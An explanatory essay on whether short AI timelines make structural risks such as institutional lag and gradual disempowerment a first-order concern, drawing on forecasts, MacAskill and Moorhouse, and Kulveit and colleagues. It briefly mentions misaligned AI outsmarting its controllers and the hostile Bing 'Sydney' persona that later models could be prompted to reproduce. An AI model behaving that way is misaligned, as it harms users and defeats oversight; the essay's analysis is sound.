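# Why Short AI Timelines Turn Attention to Structural Risks, and Whether They Should

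## The argument, its terms and its rise in 2025

An AI timeline is an estimate of how long it will take artificial intelligence to reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all of AI research without human help. Around 2020 many forecasters still thought in decades, but by 2025 several prominent ones were talking about years. Some writers argued that parliaments, courts, labour markets and welfare systems might therefore not have time to adjust, and that the failure of these institutions deserved attention alongside alignment, the better-known problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

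Structural risks are dangers that come from incentives and institutions. They can arise even when all AI systems work as designed and nobody uses them maliciously. Worry about the pace of AI has spread well beyond specialists. In GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026), António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called AI the "most challenging" issue facing humanity and warned that an unchecked race between the United States and China would end in catastrophe.

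### The inference, premise by premise

The argument has no canonical statement. Pieced together from several writers, it runs like this:

1. AI that can do most intellectual work, AI research included, arrives within a few years.
2. Institutions adjust at human speed, and faster technology does little to hurry them.
3. Institutions that have not adjusted fail badly, and sometimes irreversibly.
4. Aligning each AI system does not prevent these failures.
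5. Structural failure is therefore a first-order problem, in the same class as misaligned AI.

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse come closest to holding all five premises. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they expect AI to force decisions on the world faster than its institutions can handle them. Other writers need only some of the premises. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there. Their argument relies on premises 3 and 4 and barely uses premise 1.

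The argument needs both premise 1 and premise 2, because it depends on how fast AI progresses relative to how fast institutions adapt. A country could rewrite its tax code in time if it had thirty years to do it, even with a slow legislature, or if its legislature were very quick, even with little warning. Evidence about AI progress therefore can't settle whether the argument holds without evidence about institutions.

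The argument also depends heavily on the words "sometimes irreversibly" in premise 3. Institutions often fail in ways that can be repaired. A government botches a benefits system, people suffer, and a later government fixes it. Most institutions improved through this kind of trial and error. To put structural failure in the same class as misaligned AI, one has to show that some failures would prevent repair, for instance because the people harmed no longer have the votes, wages or legal standing to demand it.

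One objection to premise 4 is that aligned AI could help fix the institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it could help with many problems, but not with those that reach a crisis before such help is available. The premise is easiest to defend in a weaker form, which is that even if every AI system is aligned, and so does what its user wants, competition between users can lead to an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

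Many readers will conclude from premise 5 that people should put more effort into structural risks, but that conclusion needs separate support. Someone could accept all five premises and still spend all their spare time on alignment. Suppose that short timelines double the chance that a country's unemployment insurance collapses. If reform takes eight years and the shock comes in three, one more official working on reform may achieve less than they would have under longer timelines, even though the danger is greater. The value of extra effort depends on how much of the risk it can remove in the time left and on how many people are already working on the problem.

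### Four clocks in one word

"Short timelines" can mean at least four things, and the argument changes depending on which of them is short.

Forecasters usually publish the time until capable AI, which depends on the level of capability they have in mind. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group has a separate, later milestone for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A shorter timeline to the first milestone need not mean a shorter timeline to the second. A forecaster commenting under the update reported a shorter timeline to the Automated Coder than one of the group's authors had, but a longer one to expert-level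 AI.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across the economy and government. Adaptation means the changes in laws, skills, habits and organisations that let a society cope with the technology.

A short timeline can go with a slow takeoff. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks AI could plausibly do all AI research by 2028, which is a short timeline. But research also needs computer chips for training models and running experiments. If chips are the bottleneck, Anthropic could replace its entire staff with AI and only double the pace of its research. The speedup could also be twentyfold, and Wiblin says nobody knows which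 is right. If the pace only doubles, the first automated lab would arrive very soon but vastly superhuman systems would come much later.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter while its modelled takeoff had become somewhat slower. The group had changed its model to reflect that a lab must train a new system before it can benefit from better software, and that training takes time even when AI writes the software.

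Diffusion has also lagged behind capability. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models were becoming more impressive at the rate the short-timelines camp predicted, but more useful at the rate the long-timelines camp predicted.

A little arithmetic shows how the clocks combine. Let *T* be the years until capable AI, *D* the further years until it is in wide use, *S* the years before an institution begins to respond, and *A* the years its response takes. The institution is ready in time if

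*S* + *A* < *T* + *D*.

Suppose, for illustration, that capable AI is three years away and a regulator starts next year and needs seven years to finish its work. If diffusion takes ten years, the regulator finishes in year eight, five years before the AI is in wide use. If diffusion takes two years, the regulator finishes three years too late, even though the AI timeline is the same. Some harms, such as an attack with a new weapon, require no diffusion. Takeoff length also determines how long the new rules remain suitable, because a law written for AI at roughly human level may be useless for the more advanced AI that follows.

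### What makes a risk structural

Two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe, introduced the term "structural risk" in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), several years before the forecasts of 2025. At the time, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in an unintended way, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is the use of AI for unethical ends, such as faking a video for political disruption. Both categories focus on the last link in the causal chain, either the faulty system or the bad user.

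Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology shapes the environment in which people make decisions and how that environment shapes the technology. By their test, a risk is structural to the extent that changing any one agent's behaviour would leave it roughly unchanged. With an accident or a case of misuse, one can usually point to a single agent, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, whose better behaviour would have cut the risk a lot. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

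Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains worked as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways contributed, but the mechanism is clear enough either way. The worry about AI that they considered best developed works in a similar way. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a state that feared losing its deterrent would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

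Institutions also affect how machines behave. In early 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

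The Uber crash was also an accident, so the categories overlap. "Structural" describes a kind of cause, and one disaster can have several kinds of cause. Power concentration, in which a very small group gains control over most resources or decisions, is structural when competition causes it and misuse when a few people plan it, and in practice it could easily be both.

The definition does not mention speed, and a structural risk can grow over a century. The timelines argument is about one kind of structural failure, in which institutions adapt too late. Zwetsloot and Dafoe urged people to start work early on norms and institutions for AI, because these are slow to build and easier to discuss in calm conditions. They gave no date for advanced AI, and their advice did not depend on one.

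### What the forecasts did

Forecasts shortened sharply around the start of 2025. OpenAI had announced its first "reasoning" models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer. As Wiblin recounts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January that the company knew how to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that matches people across intellectual work). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was three to five years away. In April the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and its abilities grow extremely fast soon afterwards.

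Metaculus is a site that pools the predictions of many forecasters. At the beginning of 2025, its community forecast for the first general AI system was July 2031, according to Wiblin. MacAskill and Moorhouse recorded it as mid-2030 on 5 February. The question has demanding criteria, including robotics tasks and a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine. By January 2026 the forecast had moved later, to November 2033.

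Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, have stated their medians for AGI many times. A median here is the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some early entries are rough conversions from other definitions. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

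| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the turn of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Neither man's median was 2027 when the scenario came out, but many newspapers missed this and later reported a failed or postponed prophecy. The authors had called 2027 a plausible year and stressed their uncertainty.

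Forecasts lengthened in the second half of 2025 for mostly technical reasons. Developers had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make models better at messier work such as organising an event, but it largely did not. Much of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models more time to think, which is expensive to repeat. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that most paths to fully automated AI research before 2028 now required a breakthrough that departed from the trend.

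Timelines then shortened again. From December 2025 programmers found they could leave AI agents to carry out sizeable projects alone, and a later analysis suggested that the cost of thinking time was less of an obstacle than it had looked. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Wiblin said in July that his own AGI timeline had shortened by about a year since January, and thought this typical of the people he reads. Since August the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would push the real dates later.

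Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, wrote in March 2026, in a passage that Wiblin quotes, that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. He no longer saw any strong quantitative indicator that transformative AI was some way off, and he thought a relatively fast takeoff could start very soon. These claims are weaker than a forecast, since trends can be consistent with a date that nobody expects, but they combine a short timeline with a fast takeoff.

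### Did shorter forecasts cause the attention?

The dates only loosely fit the explanation that new forecasts in 2025 convinced people institutions would not be ready, and so led them to write about structural failure. Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, three months before *AI 2027*, and their long, six-author paper was presumably under way during 2024. Kokotajlo's median forecast had dropped from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and in February 2025 it was already moving slowly later. Lifland's fell by six years during 2024 and by only one in the months that followed. If shorter forecasts were the cause, the ones that mattered came mostly before 2025 and had a delayed effect.

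A delay is plausible because people do not change their research agenda in a month. MacAskill is the clearest case. Around 2017 he wrote sceptically about the idea that the present is an unusually important moment in history. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had really changed his view on timelines and now took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years.

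Shorter timelines explained why he had turned to AI at all, but he gave two other reasons for working on preparing society in particular. First, he had attended seminars in 2012 and 2013 for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, thought them unrealistic, and then watched those early ideas about misalignment become enormously influential. He thought early work on other neglected problems might have a similar influence. Second, he thought messy, big-picture questions suited someone trained in philosophy. A person with those motives might also have taken up structural risks on a twenty-year timeline.

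*Gradual Disempowerment* fits the simple story less well. Kulveit and colleagues set out six core claims, and none contains a date or requires a sudden jump in ability. The paper discusses speed in a passage on how AI may outpace the regulators who oversee human labour, but this is one of several pressures that favour replacing people with AI, and the argument does not depend on it.

Forecasters pushed back their AGI timelines in late 2025. There is little sign that interest in structural risks fell as a result, as it should have if short timelines had been sustaining it. In January 2026, after explaining why everyone's forecasts had moved back, Wiblin concluded that even ten years would not be a comfortable amount of time to prepare for the social, political and economic upheaval. On podcast feeds, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* appeared next to an interview with David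 Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, on why "aligned AI" would still kill democracy.

Two items from one podcast are thin evidence. A monthly count of papers, grants or job openings would be much better. The test is also weaker than it looks, because the forecasts did not lengthen by much. A move from 2028 to 2030 is a big revision for a forecaster but makes little difference to a ministry that needs a decade. Wiblin cites an essay in which the policy researcher Helen Toner observes that well-known sceptics who once thought human-level AI was decades away now say it is about ten years away. If ten years is still too short for institutions, the timelines explanation would predict that interest would hold steady through the winter of 2025, as it did.

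Visible effects on jobs are a rival explanation, but they fit 2025 poorly. Wiblin describes late 2025 as a time when the gap between impressive demonstrations and actual disruption in most workplaces kept growing. The explanation fits 2026 better, because by then programmers had felt their own work change.

Worry about concentrated power is a stronger candidate. MacAskill and Moorhouse put preventing extreme concentrations of power first on their list of things to do now. Kulveit and colleagues describe an existing debate about AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and cite economists who were writing about it in 2018. The worry depends mainly on believing that AI will make a few people very powerful, and less on when that will happen.

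It is also hard to tell whether people turned to structural risks because their timelines shortened or because they saw what the models could do, since better models lead to both. The systems that brought forecasts forward in early 2025 also made it easier to picture a firm or ministry with hardly any people in it. The forecasts probably made the subject urgent for those who, like MacAskill, had doubted that advanced AI was near, while much of the interest probably came from the models themselves. If so, people would stay interested even if forecasts moved back a few years, but they might lose interest if the models stopped improving for a long time.

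## The case that rapid change outruns institutions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains the fullest defence of the idea that AI will change the world faster than institutions can cope with. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast that AI will squeeze about a century of technological progress into a decade, and argue that people and the institutions they run will not speed up to match.

### A century in a decade

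MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" broadly, to include inventions, scientific discoveries and other intellectual advances. Its pace depends largely on how much research the world does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, and they think it grows at least 25-fold a year.

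The 25-fold figure comes from multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. If developers use both gains to run more copies, the number of AI workers grows 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this an underestimate, because developers can run more capable models instead of more copies.

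This growth has little effect on the world's total research while AI does a small part of it. Once AI does about as much research as humans do, a point they call parity, the total starts to grow nearly as fast as the AI part. They think parity is likely within two decades and could be a few years away. The decade of faster progress starts at parity, so "a century in a decade" is not a forecast for 2025 to 2035.

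Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double progress. People find the easy discoveries first, and researchers working side by side duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with an equation from growth economics:

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *α S*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers and *α* is a constant. They set *λ* at 0.75 to reflect duplication and *β* at 2.4 to reflect the growing difficulty of discovery. In their baseline, the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, so technology improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

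Making progress ten times faster at once requires the number of researchers to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Keeping up that pace as discoveries get harder then requires the number to grow by 40% a year, or roughly 29-fold over ten years. Together these multiply to an increase of about 620-fold, so a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to roughly double every year.

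Even their conservative scenario goes far beyond that. In it, the largest training runs have stopped growing by the time of parity and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. The equation converts that increase into more than 300 years of progress.

The need for physical experiments could slow this down. Drug trials take years no matter how many researchers are waiting for the results, and particle physics needs colliders. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with a rival model in which additional researchers soon have little to do until experiments finish. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes progress only about thirteen times faster, even if discoveries never get harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this model their case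 "no longer seems clear".

They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Mathematics and computational biology could advance quickly even if other fields are held up. With so much thinking available, researchers could also plan each experiment extremely well.

### The growth figures in 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. They divide the yearly percentage increase in AI effort (2,400%) by the increase in human effort (4%), which exaggerates the contrast. Doubling times give a better comparison. Human effort, growing 4% a year, doubles in about 18 years, while AI effort, growing 25-fold a year, doubles in under three months. By this measure, AI effort is still growing about 80 times as fast.

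The hardware figure has held up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures cover new chips, not the total stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Epoch AI also saw hints of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant.

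The estimate that running costs fall tenfold each year is less secure. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a 2022 model that cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) with a later model that cost about $0.04 and scored better on one broad exam. But a cheaper model can match an expensive one on an exam without matching it at research. Their figure for human researchers is an average for 1930 to 2015, but doubling it would hardly change the argument.

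MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of how fast AI abilities improve also looks about right. They wrote that the length of the machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, which would slightly more than triple it in a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, reported that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

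The conclusion would hold with growth well below 25-fold, but the growth has to last. If computing power alone grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years after parity, research effort would rise about 9,500-fold, about fifteen times what the equation requires. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and producing computing power even faster would take dramatic economic changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such changes, because robots could build factories that build more robots. The 2026 figures are much stronger evidence for their estimate of current growth than for that growth continuing another decade.

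### People at their usual speed

Rapid change causes trouble when technology speeds up and people don't, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. The effect is like slowing people down while technology keeps its current pace. If everything sped up tenfold, including thinking, arguing and holding elections, history would follow the same course in a tenth of the time.

In one thought experiment, the inventions of 1925 to 2025 arrive on their actual dates, but everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. Governments still have to deal with nuclear weapons, the contraceptive pill and the internet, but they have a tenth of the time to read, argue and notice mistakes.

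Their other thought experiment packs the events of the same century into the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate the real settlement, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

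The Cuban example probably exaggerates how much shorter a single crisis would be. Faster research doesn't make ships sail or ambassadors talk any faster, so a standoff at sea might still last about two weeks. But crises would come closer together, leaving less time to learn from each one. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline about eight months after the real crisis, and in the compressed century, nearly seven years' worth of events would happen in that time.

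Many institutions also have fixed schedules. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the American drug regulator's review of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. Its advisers met almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The notice gives outsiders time to prepare objections, so a faster regulator would have to give up some of that benefit or provide it another way.

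MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress creates special difficulties because people struggle to make decisions quickly enough, and that people should prepare for them now. They don't claim that faster progress is worse overall, since it would also bring cures sooner.

### The grand challenges

The decisions that worry them most are the ones they call grand challenges, meaning developments whose handling would greatly affect how good life is, now and in the future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has ten headings:

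| Grand challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems outsmart the people trying to control them |
| Highly destructive technologies | One large hangar holds enough insect-sized killer drones for everyone on Earth |
| Power-concentrating mechanisms | A dictator with an automated army no longer depends on soldiers who might disobey |
| Value lock-in mechanisms | A regime preserves its values in AI supporters whose loyalty never wavers |
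| AI agents and digital minds | Courts must decide who pays for harm an AI agent does, and whether AI systems have rights |
| Space governance | The first country to exploit the solar system's resources comes to dominate the others |
| New competitive pressures | Countries that neglect safety pull ahead, and careful ones feel forced to follow |
| Epistemic disruption | Anyone can hire superb AI persuaders for a false claim, though AI fact-checkers improve too |
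| Abundance | Incomes soar, but a few people may keep most of the gains |
| Unknown unknowns | Inventions and ideas that nobody has thought of yet |

A reader can doubt some items on the list, such as the drones or the space race, without rejecting the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many of these challenges would come even without an intelligence explosion, only more slowly. In a compressed decade, the same few ministers and judges would face them at roughly the same time. Some solutions would also conflict with each other. For example, merging rival AI projects might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would concentrate power.

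Early choices can last a long time. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027. They see such early decisions as another reason not to leave the whole list of challenges to later AI.

### Too early to know, too late to change

People have long worried that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it, a concern often called "the pacing problem". *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) connects it to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they can tell, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

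*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see them, but by then too many other things relied on cars to change them easily.

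Faster change makes the dilemma worse if people don't also learn about harms faster. Suppose it takes four years to find out what harm a technology does, and ten years for the economy to become dependent on it. Regulators then have six years in which they know enough to act and can still do so easily. If the economy becomes dependent in two years, it will already rely on the technology by the time regulators know enough to act.

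This assumes that people adopt the technology very quickly, and quick adoption also produces evidence. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. With that many users, a harm that appears within days should be easy to spot, but a slower one, such as the gradual loss of a skill, would still take years to show.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that AI was advancing so quickly and unpredictably that policymakers would often have to weigh benefits and risks without much scientific evidence, a problem it called an "evidence dilemma". The 2026 edition puts more weight on the consequences of getting the timing wrong. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

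The evidence dilemma differs a little from Collingridge's. He worried that a technology would become too entrenched to change, and Bengio and colleagues add that a bad rule can become entrenched too.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, warns that governments may get clear evidence only after their chance to act has passed. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said AI was already outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two reports are not independent sources.

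MacAskill and Moorhouse favor acting early, and compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke has come under the kitchen door. They say that little would be lost by making many of the preparations, even if the intelligence explosion never happens. That is a fair argument for training officials or studying how institutions might work, but a less convincing one for binding rules, which can do harm if lawmakers have misjudged the problem.

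Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can find mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money. To know how much to spend on it, one has to predict how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge had said such prediction was impossible. Croy answered that prediction is a matter of degree, and that people who know little about a technology should try several approaches, including some that are easy to reverse, and narrow them down as they learn.

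The historical record is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, examines several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that it has often succeeded in rich democracies. The rules typically lag and then catch up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before people began to clean them up. Estimated yearly deaths from pollution from US coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened.

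Regulators did best when they already understood how the harm came about, as with exhaust from a new type of engine, which follows known chemistry. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where a small number of expert organisations could build in several layers of protection. They struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm, with harms that depended on how people responded to a technology, and with technologies too loosely defined to regulate as one thing. The article puts AI in the last group. Most of the grand challenges also depend on how people respond, so the successes with exhaust are only modestly reassuring.

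According to the article, catching up late counts as success only if the damage doesn't suddenly become irreversible in the meantime.

### A model of the gap

A small model shows why that condition matters so much. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *G* be the gap between what technology demands of institutions and what they can handle. New technology widens the gap by *g* units a year, and institutions close it at a rate *a*, so they do more when they are further behind:

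d*G*/d*t* = *g* − *aG*

If the gap starts at zero and *g* stays constant, then after *t* years

*G* = (*g*/*a*)(1 − e^(−*at*)).

Suppose that ten units of change arrive in total, and that harm becomes irreversible if the gap ever reaches 7.

| How the ten units arrive | *a* (per year) | Largest gap | Reaches 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over ten years | 0.2 | 4.3 | No |
| In one year | 0.2 | 9.1 | Yes, after about nine months |
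| In one year, with institutions five times as fast | 1 | 6.3 | No |
| In one year, with institutions ten times as fast | 2 | 4.3 | No |
| In one year, with a quarter of the change prepared for | 0.2 | 6.8 | No |

A change that is safe when spread over ten years is disastrous when it happens in one, if institutions adapt no faster. If institutions also adapt ten times faster, the largest gap between them and the technology is the same as on the slow path, and history follows the same course at a faster pace.

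This result depends on the model having a point of no return. If harm were instead proportional to the gap and people could repair all of it, compression would bring the harm sooner but would not add to it. The gap summed over all the years until it closes is 10/*a*, or 50, on both the slow path and the fast one. By year ten, the gap has shrunk to 1.5 on the fast path but is still 4.3 on the slow path.

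The threshold matters as well. If harm became irreversible at 4, even the ten-year path would cross the threshold, and at 9.5 neither path would. Compression changes the outcome only if the threshold is somewhere in between. So anyone who relies on the speed argument has to say roughly how far institutions can fall behind before harm becomes irreversible. A seizure of power by someone with an automated army is a plausible example of such harm, because the new ruler would also control whatever might reverse it.

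In the model, institutions work harder as they fall behind. Real institutions may too, since a crisis can push a parliament to pass in a week what it had put off for years. But they may also stall when too many problems arrive at once, which would leave them further behind than the model predicts.

AI itself could raise *a*. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British officials doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the most powerful models, and urged governments to change the rules and start training staff. But using AI might not make institutions five times as fast, as they are in the table, because people would still have to agree to a regulation even if a model drafted it in minutes.

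Early notice also helps, by letting institutions start adapting before the change arrives. In the table, preparing for a quarter of the change is just enough to keep the gap below 7. It's hard to know which quarter to prepare for, though. In 1925, for example, nobody could have prepared specifically for nuclear fission. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour measures that would improve decisions in general, along with a few aimed at specific challenges.

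They also worry that each advance will look too modest to count as the start of anything. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. A trigger is useful only if a government has already decided how it will respond. If the government receives the warning and changes nothing, the gap in the model still reaches 9.1.

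## The case that the danger lies in incentives, whatever the speed

Kulveit and colleagues think that governments and markets serve ordinary people largely because they can't run without them, and that AI could remove that need however slowly it arrived. They therefore question the argument from speed, which assumes that institutions would cope if they had enough time.

They call the result gradual disempowerment, and their argument has six claims:

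1. Governments, economies and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need their labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, people lose influence over them, and the results may drift away from what people want.
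4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and eventually even the means to stay alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is hard to test. Economies and states have always needed people, so nobody has seen how they behave when they don't. Kulveit and colleagues rely on partial cases, such as countries that depend on oil, and on reasoning about incentives.

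### How people lose their hold

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP is paid to workers. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. If AI does the complex tasks too, wages will no longer be households' main source of income.

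Competition can cause this without anyone plotting it. A firm that keeps people in charge of its investments and suppliers may be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and it will lose business. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

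Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities, which limited the damage. Once AI systems produce and pass on much of culture, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers. An early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Sydney persisted partly because a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

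States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even dictators had to worry that their soldiers might refuse an order. If AI generates most tax revenue and does most of the policing and administration, elections may continue, but a government will have much less to lose by ignoring voters.

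These systems may not correct one another. The state could, for example, tax AI profits and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them, whereas governments now depend on taxpayers. Companies could also use their new wealth to fight the tax, much as the tobacco industry spent decades trying to influence both legislators and public opinion.

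### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Governments in resource-rich countries often neglect their citizens because their money comes from natural resources rather than from taxing people's work. Drago and Laine expect powerful organisations with very capable AI to lose interest in ordinary people for the same reason. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago argued that such AI is more like coal or oil than the plough or the computer, because only very wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it.

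*The Intelligence Curse* also describes how this would reach the workplace. Firms would first stop hiring at entry level, then lay off people at higher and higher levels. Young people without capital would lose the usual way of getting ahead, and those already on top might stay there for good.

Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education and collects an extra $400,000 in tax over that person's career. Even a government that cares nothing for children then has a reason to keep schools open. If AI does the work instead, the extra tax falls towards zero, and the government saves $150,000 per child by closing them. This calculation is the same whether AI took five years or fifty to become able to do the work.

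The comparison with oil also suggests that incentives don't fully determine what happens. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one because its voters could decide how the money was used. But Norway still needs most of its people to work, so its example offers only modest reassurance about a country that doesn't.

### What more time would change

Speed does play some part in the argument. In a passage on "governance gaps", Kulveit and colleagues note that employers of humans must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social contributions, while few equivalent requirements apply to AI systems. If regulators adapt more slowly than AI spreads, this difference gives firms an extra reason to replace people. Quicker regulators could close that gap, but firms would still choose AI wherever it was cheaper and better.

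Speed also matters in culture. People took decades to become wary of spam and social media addiction, and AI may produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people can learn to recognise them.

Another pressure is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to make worthless soon, even if it can't do the job yet. Suppose that training an employee costs $50,000 and brings the firm $10,000 a year. Over ten years the firm comes out $50,000 ahead. If it expects to automate the job in four years, it would lose $10,000, so it doesn't train the employee. It then has fewer skilled people and needs AI more. A forecast of short timelines could do this damage even if it turned out to be wrong.

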